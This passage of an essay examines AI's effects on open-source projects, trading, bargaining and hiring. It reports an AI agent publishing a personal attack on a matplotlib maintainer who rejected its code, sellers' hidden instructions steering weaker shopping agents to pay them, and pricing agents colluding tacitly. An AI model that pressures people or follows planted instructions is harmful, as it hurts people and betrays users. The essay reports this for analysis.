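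GitHub admits that restrictions can fall hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, and it lets each project choose its own restrictions. It also points out that the system before pull requests kept many people out, because contributors had to join a mailing list, learn the group's habits and format a patch correctly. Some of the new restrictions restore barriers that projects had spent years removing.

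### The agent that attacked a maintainer

Rejecting a machine's code can also have consequences for the person who rejects it. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a tool for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. His first post on the incident, quoted in jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), describes a surge of poor contributions from coding agents. Matplotlib had responded by requiring a human who could show that they understood any new code.

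In February 2026 Shambaugh rejected a pull request from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. An attack on him of about 1,100 words then appeared on the agent's blog, which he took as an attempt to shame him into accepting the code. The agent's owner later came forward anonymously, as Shambaugh recounts in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me – The Operator Came Forward*. The owner described the agent as a social experiment in fixing scientific software, and said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it beforehand. Most of their guidance came in messages of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me".

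The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down if it was right. Nothing in the file instructed it to harm anyone. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without instruction or approval, a 20% chance that the owner directed the attack, and a 5% chance that a human wrote it while posing as an AI. Nobody has verified the owner's story. The agent later posted an apology and has stopped working on GitHub.

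Shambaugh argues that exactly how independently the agent acted matters little to victims, because personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. One case doesn't show that such attacks are common. But if maintainers come to expect one each time they refuse a contribution, they have another reason to shut strangers out.

Agents can also do a less visible harm, which may be more widespread, by taking tasks meant for beginners. The task this agent chose had a label that projects use to mark good first tasks for newcomers. Maintainers could often do these tasks faster themselves, but they leave them open so that beginners can learn the project. An agent that takes one saves the project a little work but takes away a beginner's chance to learn.

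### Keeping out scrapers

Software projects are also burdened by scrapers, which are programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to collect training data for AI. Xe Iaso, who runs the company behind an anti-scraper defense called Anubis, writes in *Rolling the ladder up behind us* (2025) that scrapers have swamped libraries and universities, and that code-hosting servers have used 64 processor cores to answer the same requests repeatedly. AI companies are the stated reason for Anubis, although Iaso can only guess why anyone would copy the same pages so often.

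Anubis is software that makes a visitor's browser solve a small computing puzzle before a website shows the page. If the puzzle takes one second, a person barely notices, but a scraper that solves it afresh for each of a million pages needs about 278 hours of computing time. At 3 cents an hour, that would cost only about $8. The puzzle is therefore more useful against crude scrapers that can't run it than against a rich company that can. It also blocks people who turn off scripts in their browsers for safety, and it takes longer on an old phone.

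LWN has used a lighter barrier, an extra page that readers have to click through if they aren't logged in. It slightly inconveniences anonymous readers and keeps almost nobody out. Most people would probably accept both measures if the alternative were a site that didn't load. But someone who only wants to read a program's instructions now sometimes has to get past a barrier meant to stop bots.

### Android and the right to publish an app

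A programmer who can't get into someone else's project can start her own, but she still has to get it to users. On September 30, 2026, Google began requiring developers to verify their identity before phones would install their apps in the normal way. So far the rule covers apps from seven participating stores in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. From January 2027 it will cover those stores in every country and then, over several months, every other source of apps, according to Help Net Security's *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (2026). The rule applies only to certified devices, which come with Google's services. By one count in The Hacker News' *Google Sets Sept. 30 Deadline for Android Developer Verification in Four Countries*, these make up more than 95% of Android devices outside China.

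Developers have to give Google their name, address, email address, phone number and a copy of an identity document. Google's *Android developer verification* (2026) says this is to stop malicious people from hiding behind anonymity, and it doesn't mention AI. The case is therefore weak evidence that AI attacks lead to exclusion, but better evidence of what happens when a company responds to fraud by checking everyone's identity.

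Techzine's *Google to require registration for Android developers, starting in September* reports Google's main figure, that malware is 50 times more common in apps from outside sources than in those from its own store. Even if that is right, it doesn't show how much malware an identity check will stop, since criminals can use stolen or rented identities. The check should at least make it harder for a banned developer to come back under a new name.

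Independent developers object that Google will decide who may publish software for phones that other people own. F-Droid, a store for free and open-source apps, considers the rule a threat to its existence, and the makers of the Brave browser worry that one company will hold every Android developer's personal details. Keep Android Open's *Your phone is about to stop being yours* warns that the rule will cover "every app and every device, worldwide, with no opt-out".

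That is an overstatement, because the same page describes an opt-out that lets a user install an unregistered app after nine steps and a 24-hour wait. The delay makes some sense, since a scammer pressing a victim over the phone to install something will find it hard to keep up the pressure for a day. But someone who wants a harmless app also has to switch on a developer mode, read several warnings and come back the next day. Most people won't, so a small developer may lose nearly all her potential users without a formal ban.

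Google has made some concessions to students and hobbyists, who can share an app without paying a fee or showing identification. It has also raised the limit for these accounts from 20 devices to 50. Registered apps already make up more than 99% of Android installs, which suggests that most users will lose very little. That figure is less informative about the effect on developers, because an app with 300 users adds almost nothing to the total. Someone who writes a privacy tool for people under a hostile government may have that few users, and may also have a very good reason not to give anyone identification.

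### Who gets the best defensive tools

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding security flaws to release to the public. It gave selected organizations access under a program called Project Glasswing so they could repair their software first. Stenberg accepted an offer of access for curl through the Linux Foundation and signed a contract, but weeks passed and the access never came. Someone who did have access ran the model on curl and sent him a report on May 6. Smaller projects are unlikely to get early access if curl, one of the world's most widely used programs, had to wait.

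For curl, the delay seems to have mattered little. The report listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but curl's security team agreed with only one, a minor flaw. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes over the previous 8 to 10 months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing, but said that any project that had never used such tools would probably find a huge number of problems. Projects that have never been scanned with any tool therefore have the most to lose from unequal access.

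On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards send some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). The two-month gap may have given the selected organizations a useful head start. A request to find flaws in a program can look the same from its maintainer as from an attacker. A volunteer whose legitimate request triggers the safeguards gets a weaker tool for defending her own code, which is another kind of wrongful block.

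Anthropic has since offered to scan important open-source projects for free. In September, its OSS Scanner found a serious flaw in curl that could have let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine, though only under unlikely conditions. Stenberg's verdict in May therefore didn't mean that there were no serious flaws left for AI to find. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that the next batch, sent all at once on November 5, contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Curl's maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and dismissed four. Acting on one of those four would have introduced the weakness it described. Stenberg may reconsider taking part if the findings stay this minor.

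The service is for critical projects, which probably leaves out the program that prints Ines's labels. That program may have one maintainer and a few thousand users, too few to attract attackers before AI made it easier to search its code for flaws.

### Could unaided human code become too risky?

So far, most of the new rules restrict machines. Matplotlib requires a human who understands each change, and no project described here refuses code because a person wrote it without AI. But projects could have a reason to adopt such a rule, because AI makes mistakes easier to find. Stenberg says that when curl announces a fix, many researchers give it to AI models to look for similar mistakes. A careless line that once went unnoticed for ten years might now be found within a week.

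Suppose, using invented figures, that one in 50 patches written by people contains a security flaw and that an AI reviewer catches nine out of ten of these flaws. One flaw then gets through for every 500 patches. If AI-written patches let through one in 1,000 after the same review, refusing human code would prevent one flaw in every 1,000 patches. That difference would be tolerable in software for a label printer, but might not be in a program with 20 billion installations. On these numbers, reviewing everyone's code prevents far more flaws than banning human code, and the most critical projects would have the strongest reason to do both.

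Curl already has AI tools review pull requests alongside human reviewers, and Stenberg says the code would be worse without them. A person can still write a patch without AI, but curl no longer merges it without an AI review. That seems reasonable as long as the project pays for the review. If contributors had to pay for it themselves, or had to use a particular company's model, people without money would again be at a disadvantage.

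People are more likely to lose this work because maintainers stop needing their patches. Once Ines has explained what goes wrong with her labels, the maintainer's own agent could write the four-line fix in less time than it takes to review hers. Her report could remain welcome long after her code stops being useful, because it describes a problem that left her with a pile of misprinted labels. Stenberg finds that AI tools tend to report problems no user has ever run into, whereas people report what got in their way. However, Ines would no longer learn much by sending her report.

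### People who build their own software

AI also lets people make software who never could before. If the label project won't take Ines's fix, she can ask an agent to change her own copy of the program, which an open-source license allows. Or she might have it write a new program that does only what she needs. On Android, Google's free hobbyist account would let her share it with a few friends in the trade. She doesn't need a maintainer's approval for any of this, so being excluded from a project harms her less than being excluded from a marketplace would.

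Her fix won't reach other users, though, and she'll have to reapply it whenever the original program changes. She may also be unable to tell whether her new program is safe, which matters more if it stores her customers' addresses. But a shopkeeper who can repair her own tools has a kind of control she lacked when only programmers could do it.

GitHub's figures also suggest growth, with merged pull requests rising from about 25 million in January 2023 to more than 90 million a month by mid-2026. That counts against any claim that people are generally being shut out of software. It doesn't show how outside contributors are faring, because the total doesn't separate their work from that of a project's own staff, or code that people wrote from code that agents wrote for them.

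Iaso welcomes the growth and wants more people to build things, but worries that companies want experienced programmers without training beginners. Beginners have long been able to learn from experts for free in open source projects. Curl is short of experts who can tell a dangerous flaw from a harmless bug. A project that closes itself to newcomers saves its experts' time now but may have fewer experts in ten years.

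## Trading, bargaining and job hunting against automated counterparties

Ines and the maintainer of her label program both want the labels to print properly, but buyers and sellers want different prices. If one side has a machine that reacts faster or bargains better, the other side usually gets a worse deal. Deals are therefore a good test of premise 4, that people lose to machines on speed, volume or price. Financial markets have the longest record because traders automated them first.

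### Picking off old prices

Suppose a dealer is offering a share for $100 when news arrives that makes it worth $101. The dealer tries to withdraw the offer, but a faster trader accepts it first, and the dealer loses $1. Everyone saw the news at the same moment, so the trader's only advantage was speed. If this happens in one trade in 20, the dealer loses an average of 5 cents a trade and has to charge about 5 cents more on every trade to stay in business, including trades with ordinary investors who never tried to race anyone.

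Economists call this latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a computer responds. A faster dealer can withdraw the offer in time, so both sides keep paying for faster systems. They have rented space next to exchanges and built microwave links between trading centers. Firms that once measured their lead in thousandths of a second now measure it in millionths or even billionths.

Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, worked out what these races cost. Ordinary market data leaves out failed orders, so it doesn't show that anyone lost a race. They obtained nine weeks of messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange from 2015, including those about failed orders. There was about one race a minute for shares in each of the 100 largest companies, and the winner typically beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second.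 Races made up about 22% of trading in those shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

The average race was worth only about £2. Spread over all trading outside races, the cost came to about 0.005%, or 53p for someone buying £10,000 of shares. Across the world's stock markets, the races are worth around $5 billion a year. A saver would hardly notice 53p, but anyone trying to make a living by posting prices by hand would lose nearly every race. People on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades in the early 2000s, but machines have since replaced them almost completely in that work.

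One proposed remedy is the frequent batch auction. Exchanges normally process orders one at a time, in the order they arrive. In a batch auction, the exchange would collect orders for a fraction of a second and then fill them together at a single price, so traders would gain nothing by arriving a millionth of a second early. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut what investors pay for immediate trades by 17%. They calculated this from the profits of the races, not from data from an exchange that had switched. When they wrote, regulators hadn't agreed on whether to step in. Exchanges sell fast connections and data, so they would lose income if speed stopped mattering.

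### Twenty thousand trades at absurd prices

Speed can cost people far more on a bad day. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, a 2010 report by two American regulators, the CFTC and SEC. On the afternoon of May 6, a mutual fund company started selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index. Its program was set to sell an amount equal to 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

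High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the finding that in 14 seconds these traders traded over 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their holdings. Those trades counted toward the volume that set the fund's pace, so the more the machines traded with each other, the faster the fund's program sold. Buyers had almost disappeared when an automatic safeguard stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied as soon as trading resumed.

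Some individual shares kept falling. Over 20,000 trades, many of them for ordinary customers, went through at prices 60% or more away from those of a few minutes earlier. Some of these customers had left stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops to a chosen level. The orders worked as instructed, but they sold at prices the customers would never have accepted. Most shares were back to normal little more than half an hour after the fund began selling. The exchanges later cancelled the trades that were at least 60% off, but sales at half price stood.

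Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders didn't change their trading pattern as prices fell. This fits the argument that machines can hurt bystanders while working as their owners intended. However, the crash began with one investor's careless program, so it is weak evidence that attackers and defenders push each other to escalate.

The five-second pause also provides some evidence for batch auctions. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders, but the exchange filled none of them. It then set a single opening price by auction, which is close to what supporters of batch auctions want exchanges to do all day. One afternoon proves little, and the recovery could have begun anyway, but batching orders seems to have worked in this case.

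### Why small investors did well

Most people who buy shares have gained from automation. Aquilina and colleagues say the switch from human to electronic trading clearly lowered costs overall, mainly in its early years. In October 2019, American discount brokers widely stopped charging commissions. ECU College of Business' *How free is free?* (2024) summarizes a study by Adams, Kasten and Kelley, which found that small investors' total costs fell substantially, even allowing for slightly worse prices. A $5 commission on a $1,000 trade is half a percent, nearly 100 times what the races between high-speed traders cost.

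Small investors don't have to be fast, because they trade through brokers. Many brokers pass their customers' orders to large trading firms, which often pay the brokers for them. The firms compete for these orders because small investors are unlikely to be exploiting a price the firm hasn't yet updated.

She may still get a worse price than she could have. InvestmentNews' *Free trading costs retail investors $34 billion a year, study says* describes an experiment in which professors placed the same trades at the same time with five commission-free brokers. They estimated that investors would save $34 billion a year if the best of the five handled their orders instead of the fourth best. Few customers would notice the difference, since hardly anyone places the same order with more than one broker.

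People who try to beat the market from hour to hour do much worse. Chicago Booth's *The High Price of Cheaper Stock Trades* reports on day traders who were losing about 6% of their portfolios a year. After a tax cut made trading cheaper, they traded more and lost about 9%. Taking part doesn't pay for them, so they meet the main test for displacement, though they haven't left and their money may not be going to automated traders. Someone who buys a share and keeps it for ten years isn't competing in this kind of trading.

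### Online poker

A saver can make money even if everyone she trades with is smarter, because the companies she owns shares in make money. In online poker, players' winnings come from other players' losses, and the site takes a cut. In 2019 Pluribus, a bot from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em, one of the most popular forms of the game.

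Suppose a casual player brings $100 to a site and loses $5 an hour to better players and the site's fee. Her money buys 20 hours of entertainment. If bots raise her losses to $20 an hour, it buys only five, and she may quit. The remaining players then have to win from a smaller and tougher group, so others may quit too.

Giving her a bot of her own wouldn't help. If equally good bots fill all six seats, each breaks even on average before the site's fee and loses money after it. The bot would also be playing instead of her. Brokers could bring small investors into an automated market because both sides of a share trade can come out ahead, but poker players can win only what others lose.

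Poker bots displace mainly weak players, so poker sites ban them. Sites can look for accounts that play for too many hours, respond with suspiciously regular timing or stay too close to the mathematically best strategy. Casual players make too many mistakes to be confused with bots, so the people wrongly blocked are mainly strong players, such as professionals who have trained for years with poker software. Suppose a site has 99,000 human players and 1,000 bots, and its filter catches 90% of the bots and wrongly flags 0.5% of the people. The site would freeze 900 bots and 495 people, so more than a third of the frozen accounts would belong to people.

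Bans probably work better on poker sites than on forums, because a poker account holds money that the site can seize and return to players who lost to the bot. Opening another account may also require a new identity document. Online poker has survived as a business long after programs learned to beat professionals, which suggests that bans help. It is hard to say how much, because only the sites see every hand, and they have good reason not to reveal how many bots they miss.

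### Agents that haggle

People can also send AI agents to bargain for them, and the result may depend on whose agent is better. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. Sixty-nine of the company's employees told an AI what they wanted to buy and sell, received $100 each, and let their agents haggle without consulting them again. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including the purchase of a snowboard identical to one the buyer already had.

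Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of these, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. Each difference is about a fifth of the median price, which was $12. A broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku was selling it and for $65 when Opus was. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

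The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, participants rated deals made by Opus 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed versions, 17 preferred their results from Opus and 11 preferred those from Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a real difference. But the result makes sense, because someone who gets $38 for a broken bike has no reason to suspect that another agent would have got $65.

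Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a smaller gap for buyers. They had nine AI models take turns as buyer and seller in simulated haggling over real cars, electronic devices and homes. As a baseline, they had one of the stronger models, DeepSeek-R1, bargain with itself. Against DeepSeek-R1, weaker buyers paid 1% to 2% more than in the baseline, which would be $200 to $400 on a $20,000 car, while weaker sellers took in 7% to 14% less.

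The gap may be smaller partly because both agents in the simulation knew the item's retail price, whereas a broken bike has no published retail price. If so, a public record of what similar things have sold for could protect people with weak agents, and it would cost them less than a better agent.

The weaker agents also made basic mistakes. Some told the seller their budget when asked and then paid more than the retail price. The worst model exceeded its user's spending limit nearly 12% of the time, and the problem was worse when the budget was low. People with little money may get the cheapest agents and therefore suffer most from their errors.

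*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and how well it bargained, although larger models did better within Google's Gemini series. Every model did worse as a buyer when there was only one seller. For a shopper, having a choice of sellers may matter more than having a clever agent.

Speed had a much larger effect than skill in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025). Agents for up to 100 customers bought from agents for up to 300 businesses. The customers' agents chose the first offer they received 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third. The researchers estimated that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In a market like this, Ines, who answers messages at lunch, would lose the sale to someone who sold a worse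 towel but replied within a second.

That would be displacement, but it looks fairly easy to prevent. The marketplace could hold all offers for an hour and then show them together, as in a batch auction. Developers could also make the customers' agents wait and compare offers. The experiment didn't include such a rule, so it is unclear how much it would help. Giving the agents more to compare left customers worse off. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

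Dishonest sellers also had an advantage, but only over some models. Bansal and colleagues let businesses add invented awards, fake reviews or hidden instructions to their descriptions. The hidden instructions often led the weaker models to send all their payments to the dishonest business. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, which suggests that better models can protect the customers who have them. The newest models in the experiment came out in 2025, and later ones may also be less hasty.

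Project Deal and both simulations set agents against agents. They don't show how a person bargaining for herself would do, so they support premise 4 only indirectly. The employees with Haiku weren't displaced, because they still made deals they considered fair. They made about two fewer deals each than they would have with Opus, at slightly worse prices.

### Prices that stop falling

The rival shop that copied Ines's pattern cut its price eleven times in one night. When several sellers use pricing software, prices can rise instead. Suppose two shops sell the same towel, which costs each of them $10, to 100 buyers a day. Both charge $18, sell 50 towels and make $400 a day. If one cuts its price to $17, it gets all the buyers and makes $700 a day until the other shop matches that price.

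If the other shop checks prices once a week, the cut earns an extra $2,100 in profit. If its software matches the cut within a minute, the extra profit is about 21 cents, and afterward both shops make only $350 a day. Neither has a reason to cut its price, so buyers go on paying $18. Economists call this tacit collusion, because the sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. That makes it hard to prosecute under laws that require an agreement.

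Bansal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which pairs of AI agents did collude. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Agentic AI*, point out that buyers will also have agents, which could weaken or strengthen collusion, but they have no data on which is more likely. Buyers' agents would probably weaken it if they asked each shop for a private offer, since a shop can't match a price it doesn't see. Checking public prices more often would change little, because the shops' software already tracks them.

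Buyers who overpay in this way haven't suffered any of the argument's three losses. They can still take part, nobody has shut them out, and they decide for themselves what to buy. Ines might even benefit, because she would do better beside two shops that hold their price at $18 than beside one that undercuts her all night, though her customers would pay more.

### Job applications that no longer tell employers much

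A good job application used to take effort, and employers could judge applicants by that effort because someone who understood the job could write a tailored letter more easily than someone who didn't. Economists use the word "signal" for a sign of quality that takes effort to produce, and a signal loses its value when anyone can produce it with almost no effort.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied about 61,000 coding jobs on Freelancer.com with budgets of $30 to $250, along with the 2.7 million applications for them. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a noticeably better-tailored application helped a worker as much as lowering her price by $26. Tailoring also predicted whether she would complete the job. Once AI writing was common, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted who would finish.

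| Average on Freelancer.com | Before ChatGPT | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Chance that an application wins (before = 100) | 100 | 45 |
| Time spent on an application | 88 seconds | 65 seconds |
| Winning bid | $113 | $108 |
| Share of jobs filled (before = 100) | 100 | 97 |

Workers now need to send 2.2 applications to have the same chance that one used to give them. Each application takes less time to write, but on these averages 2.2 of them take about 60% longer in total than one used to.

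Galdin and Silbert then used the earlier data to build a model of the market and removed applications as a signal. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth for ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to have higher costs, so they were at a disadvantage when price counted for more. Average pay fell by 5%. Employers were about as well off as before because lower pay made up for weaker work, so they have little reason to spend money on fixing the problem.

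The simulation is an extreme case, because employers may still learn something from real applications. Actual winning bids fell by nearly 5%, as in the model, but a lot else changed in those years. Nearly as many jobs are filled as before, so the people who lose in this market lose mainly to other people with AI. But an able worker who can't afford to lower her price may find that applying is no longer worthwhile, and so be displaced by the volume of applications.

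Employers can't read everything either. Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?* quotes Galdin as saying that about 60 applications arrive within a few minutes. At five minutes each, reading 63 applications would take more than five hours, for a job that pays $108. So employers start from the site's ordering of applicants. Freelancer.com's software ranks them mostly by their reputation and past work on the site, and doesn't factor in what they wrote or how much they charge.

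This is hard on newcomers, who have no past work to rank. If an employer stops reading after the first 20 applicants, the software has in effect excluded an able programmer in fiftieth place, even though nobody rejected her. It also does this for very little benefit, since Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could see about workers, including reputation, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability.

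Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright (2026) show in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* that AI can, in theory, either raise or lower the number of mistakes employers make in hiring. It might prevent some mistakes, for example, by helping a good programmer whose written English is poor. In their experiments, however, evaluators' errors in judging expertise rose by 4% to 9% when candidates could use AI. The evaluators also wanted 6% to 9% more of other kinds of evidence, such as background checks, which cost more than reading what candidates write. Applicants may have to do some of the extra work. An unpaid two-hour test for each of 30 applications adds up to 60 hours, which someone with a job and children may not have.

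Telling recruiters about AI use might restore some of the value job applications have lost as signals. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments with cover letters. AI improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but this didn't lead to more interviews because the improvements were mostly to standard passages that mattered little. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people.

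But recruiters have to know which letters those are. Freelancer.com has its own AI writing tool, which produced 14% of the later applications, and employers can't see who used it. The site could tell employers, but workers would probably switch to a chatbot the site can't detect, much as people who reported flaws to curl stopped admitting to using AI. An employer could learn more by paying three applicants $20 each for a short trial. That makes sense for a permanent job, but it would add $60 to the cost of a $108 job.

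## Whether people keep an economic role as workers and owners

Ines, the tea-towel seller, could lose her business to competition even if nobody attacked it, as premise 4 allows. This could happen if a towel cost her $12 to make, counting her own time, while a rival's machines could design, print and pack one for $6, and enough customers switched.

People might still keep an economic role even if machines can do their jobs well. Machines may be more useful in other work, which would leave some jobs to people, and some buyers may prefer things that people make. If neither keeps people employed, they might live on income from machines they partly own.

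### Trading with a machine that is better at everything

Suppose a machine beats Ines at both designing patterns and printing towels.

| | Patterns per hour | Towels per hour | Patterns given up per towel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Ines | 1 | 4 | 1/4 |

Ines has what economists call a comparative advantage in printing, because she gives up fewer patterns for each towel than the machine does. If she works alone and splits an eight-hour day evenly, she ends up with 4 patterns and 16 towels. If she prints all day and trades 16 of her 32 towels for 8 patterns, she ends up with 8 patterns and still has 16 towels. The machine's owner gains too, because he trades away 8 patterns for those 16 towels, and printing them himself would have meant making 16 fewer patterns.

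Noah Smith, in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, uses this principle to argue that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at everything. The argument works only if machine time is limited, and Smith thinks it will be, because computing power is limited. In his example, computing power that could do $1,000 worth of a doctor's work could do $2,000 worth of engineering instead. It then makes sense to leave the medical work to a human doctor, even though she produces only $200 of value. Smith argues that more computing power wouldn't change this, because a richer society would keep finding more valuable uses for it.

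Trade leaves Ines better off than working alone, but she may still earn too little to pay her rent. Nobody will give her more for a towel than the machine's owner would charge. If an hour of machine time costs $60 and a machine-printed towel costs $5, her four towels an hour bring in at most $20. If machine time falls to $3 an hour, she can earn at most $1 an hour, even though her comparative advantage hasn't changed. The machines' owners also need land and electricity to run them, and may outbid her for both.

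Smith raises this danger himself. Horses were still relatively good at pulling things after cars arrived, but city land had become too valuable to use for stables. He therefore favors limits on how much land and energy data centers may use. He also doubts that energy will be the only limit on computing, because the cost of a chip factory has tended to double every four years.

In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling that low within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in any job. Barnett writes output as Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ, where A is technology, L is labor, K is capital such as factories, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage is what one more worker adds to output, or aY/L. AGI would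 in effect increase L hugely. If labor and capital both grow n-fold while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by n⁻ᶜ, so it falls.

| What grows 1,000-fold | Land's exponent (c) | Wage afterward (before = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Labor only (with a = 0.6) | 0.05 | 6 |
| Labor and capital | 0.05 | 71 |
| Labor and capital | 0.5 | 3 |

The first row fits Barnett's worry about the near future, because software can multiply much faster than railways and factories. Land matters less at first. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put natural resources' share of world income at about 5%, as in the second row. They expect this share to rise eventually if solar panels and robot factories fill the world, which would bring the economy closer to the third row.

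The table holds technology fixed. If AI doubled A, wages would double in every row, more than offsetting the loss in the second row but not in the others. Barnett thinks invention could keep wages up for many years, until it runs into physical limits. In the past, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because workers died and the survivors could ask for more. If machines needed less energy than people do, wages could stay below subsistence.

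In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, reaches a less grim conclusion. He separates bottleneck work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from supplementary work, which doesn't. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while crafts and hospitality are probably supplementary. If only people did a bottleneck task, its output would stay fixed while everything else grew, so machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, perhaps alongside people. They may never take over some supplementary work because, in Fortune's (2026) summary, it isn't important enough to bother replacing.

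In Restrepo's model, workers earn no more than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them. Wages are still higher on average than before AGI, but they stop growing with the economy, so labor's share of income falls toward zero. He and Barnett differ mainly over land. Restrepo lets computing power and the energy it uses grow without limit, while Barnett's economy eventually runs out of land.

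Robots could also prove harder to build than software. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) notes that moving around and handling objects may take far more computing than mathematics does. If so, people could keep some physical bottleneck work for a long time, and that work would give them a share of the growing economy. Ines would then be more likely to keep her printing work than her pattern work.

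### When the other bidders are machines

AI agents may also underbid the freelancers who compete with them. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar, 2026) describes a simulated freelance market called AI-Work. Eight language models and two simple programs competed for 16 jobs a round over 100 rounds. In each round, an agent could either bid for jobs or train, and it could hold up to three jobs at once. GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share of the market, 15%, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget.

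Prices fell further when agents could see the previous round's winning bids. The agents kept undercutting one another and spent less time training. Sealed bids reduced both problems, and paying for quality led agents to train more.

Agents can also do many jobs at once, which lets those with the best reputations take most of the work. In runs with 100 agents that acted at random, Chiu and colleagues measured inequality on a scale from 0, where all agents get the same, to 1, where one agent gets everything. Inequality fell from 0.70 with one kind of job to 0.24 with 64 kinds, because agents could build reputations in different specialties.

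No people took part in AI-Work, which Chiu and colleagues present as a test bed rather than a copy of a real market. It can't show how many freelancers would lose their living, but it suggests that someone who needs $80 a day for rent and food would often lose to a bidder with no such needs. Sealed bids would be a cheap way for a real platform to slow the fall in prices, but they wouldn't give clients a reason to hire that person.

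### Whether buyers want human work

People might have better taste than machines, or customers might like to buy from people. *Creative destruction*, by John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann, tested both ideas in three preregistered studies with 1,025 American participants.

In Study 1, 296 people designed small computer games by telling an AI coding agent how to improve a plain black-and-white original. They had three rounds of changes and tried the game between rounds. For comparison, a language model wrote one request to the same coding agent and could not try the result. The participants then acted as customers and stated the most they would pay, up to $1, to play a game for at least a minute instead of its original. A random draw set the price, and they paid it only if it was below their limit, so they had no reason to misstate what the game was worth to them.

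On average, customers were willing to pay $0.47 for a game the AI had designed alone and $0.37 for one a person had designed. Study 2 recruited 180 people with creative jobs, including 51 from the video game industry. The 549 customers in Study 3 also valued the professionals' games less than the AI's, and rated the AI's games as more fun, more creative and more polished. Before they saw the AI's idea, amateur designers expected customers to pay 9 cents more for their own games than for the AI's, and professionals expected 17 cents more.

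Telling customers whether a human or an AI had designed a game made no clear difference to what they would pay. Across the studies, they would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they didn't know who the designer was and 6.0 cents more when they did. Telling them that their money would go to the human designer didn't help the human-designed games. Without labels, customers couldn't tell the two kinds of game apart.

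Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that the sums were small, that people played for only about a minute, and that designing a game took minutes instead of weeks. They are less sure about markets with stars, such as music or books. Their "human" games were partly made by AI and labeled that way. Someone who would pay extra for a towel Ines printed by hand might not pay extra for a game that a stranger asked an AI to make.

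Even so, the experiment is bad news for people who hope to earn a living by directing AI. About 81% of the designers were at least moderately proud of their games. They would lose that pride if AI took over the work, and economic statistics such as national income would count the better games but miss that loss.

Ben Thompson takes the opposite view in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, a reply to Trammell and Patel. He thinks people will value human work because a human did it, and expects plentiful AI art to make human art more desirable. When he wrote in January 2026, at least ten social apps built around people ranked above Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-made videos. He also expects new kinds of work. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture. Two centuries later 1% did, and many of the rest had jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He admits his optimism may be self-interested,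 since he sells his own writing and podcasts.

People who left farming went into work that tractors couldn't do, so that history is less reassuring if AI can learn the new jobs too. Thompson's argument therefore depends on customers wanting a person even when a machine does the job equally well.

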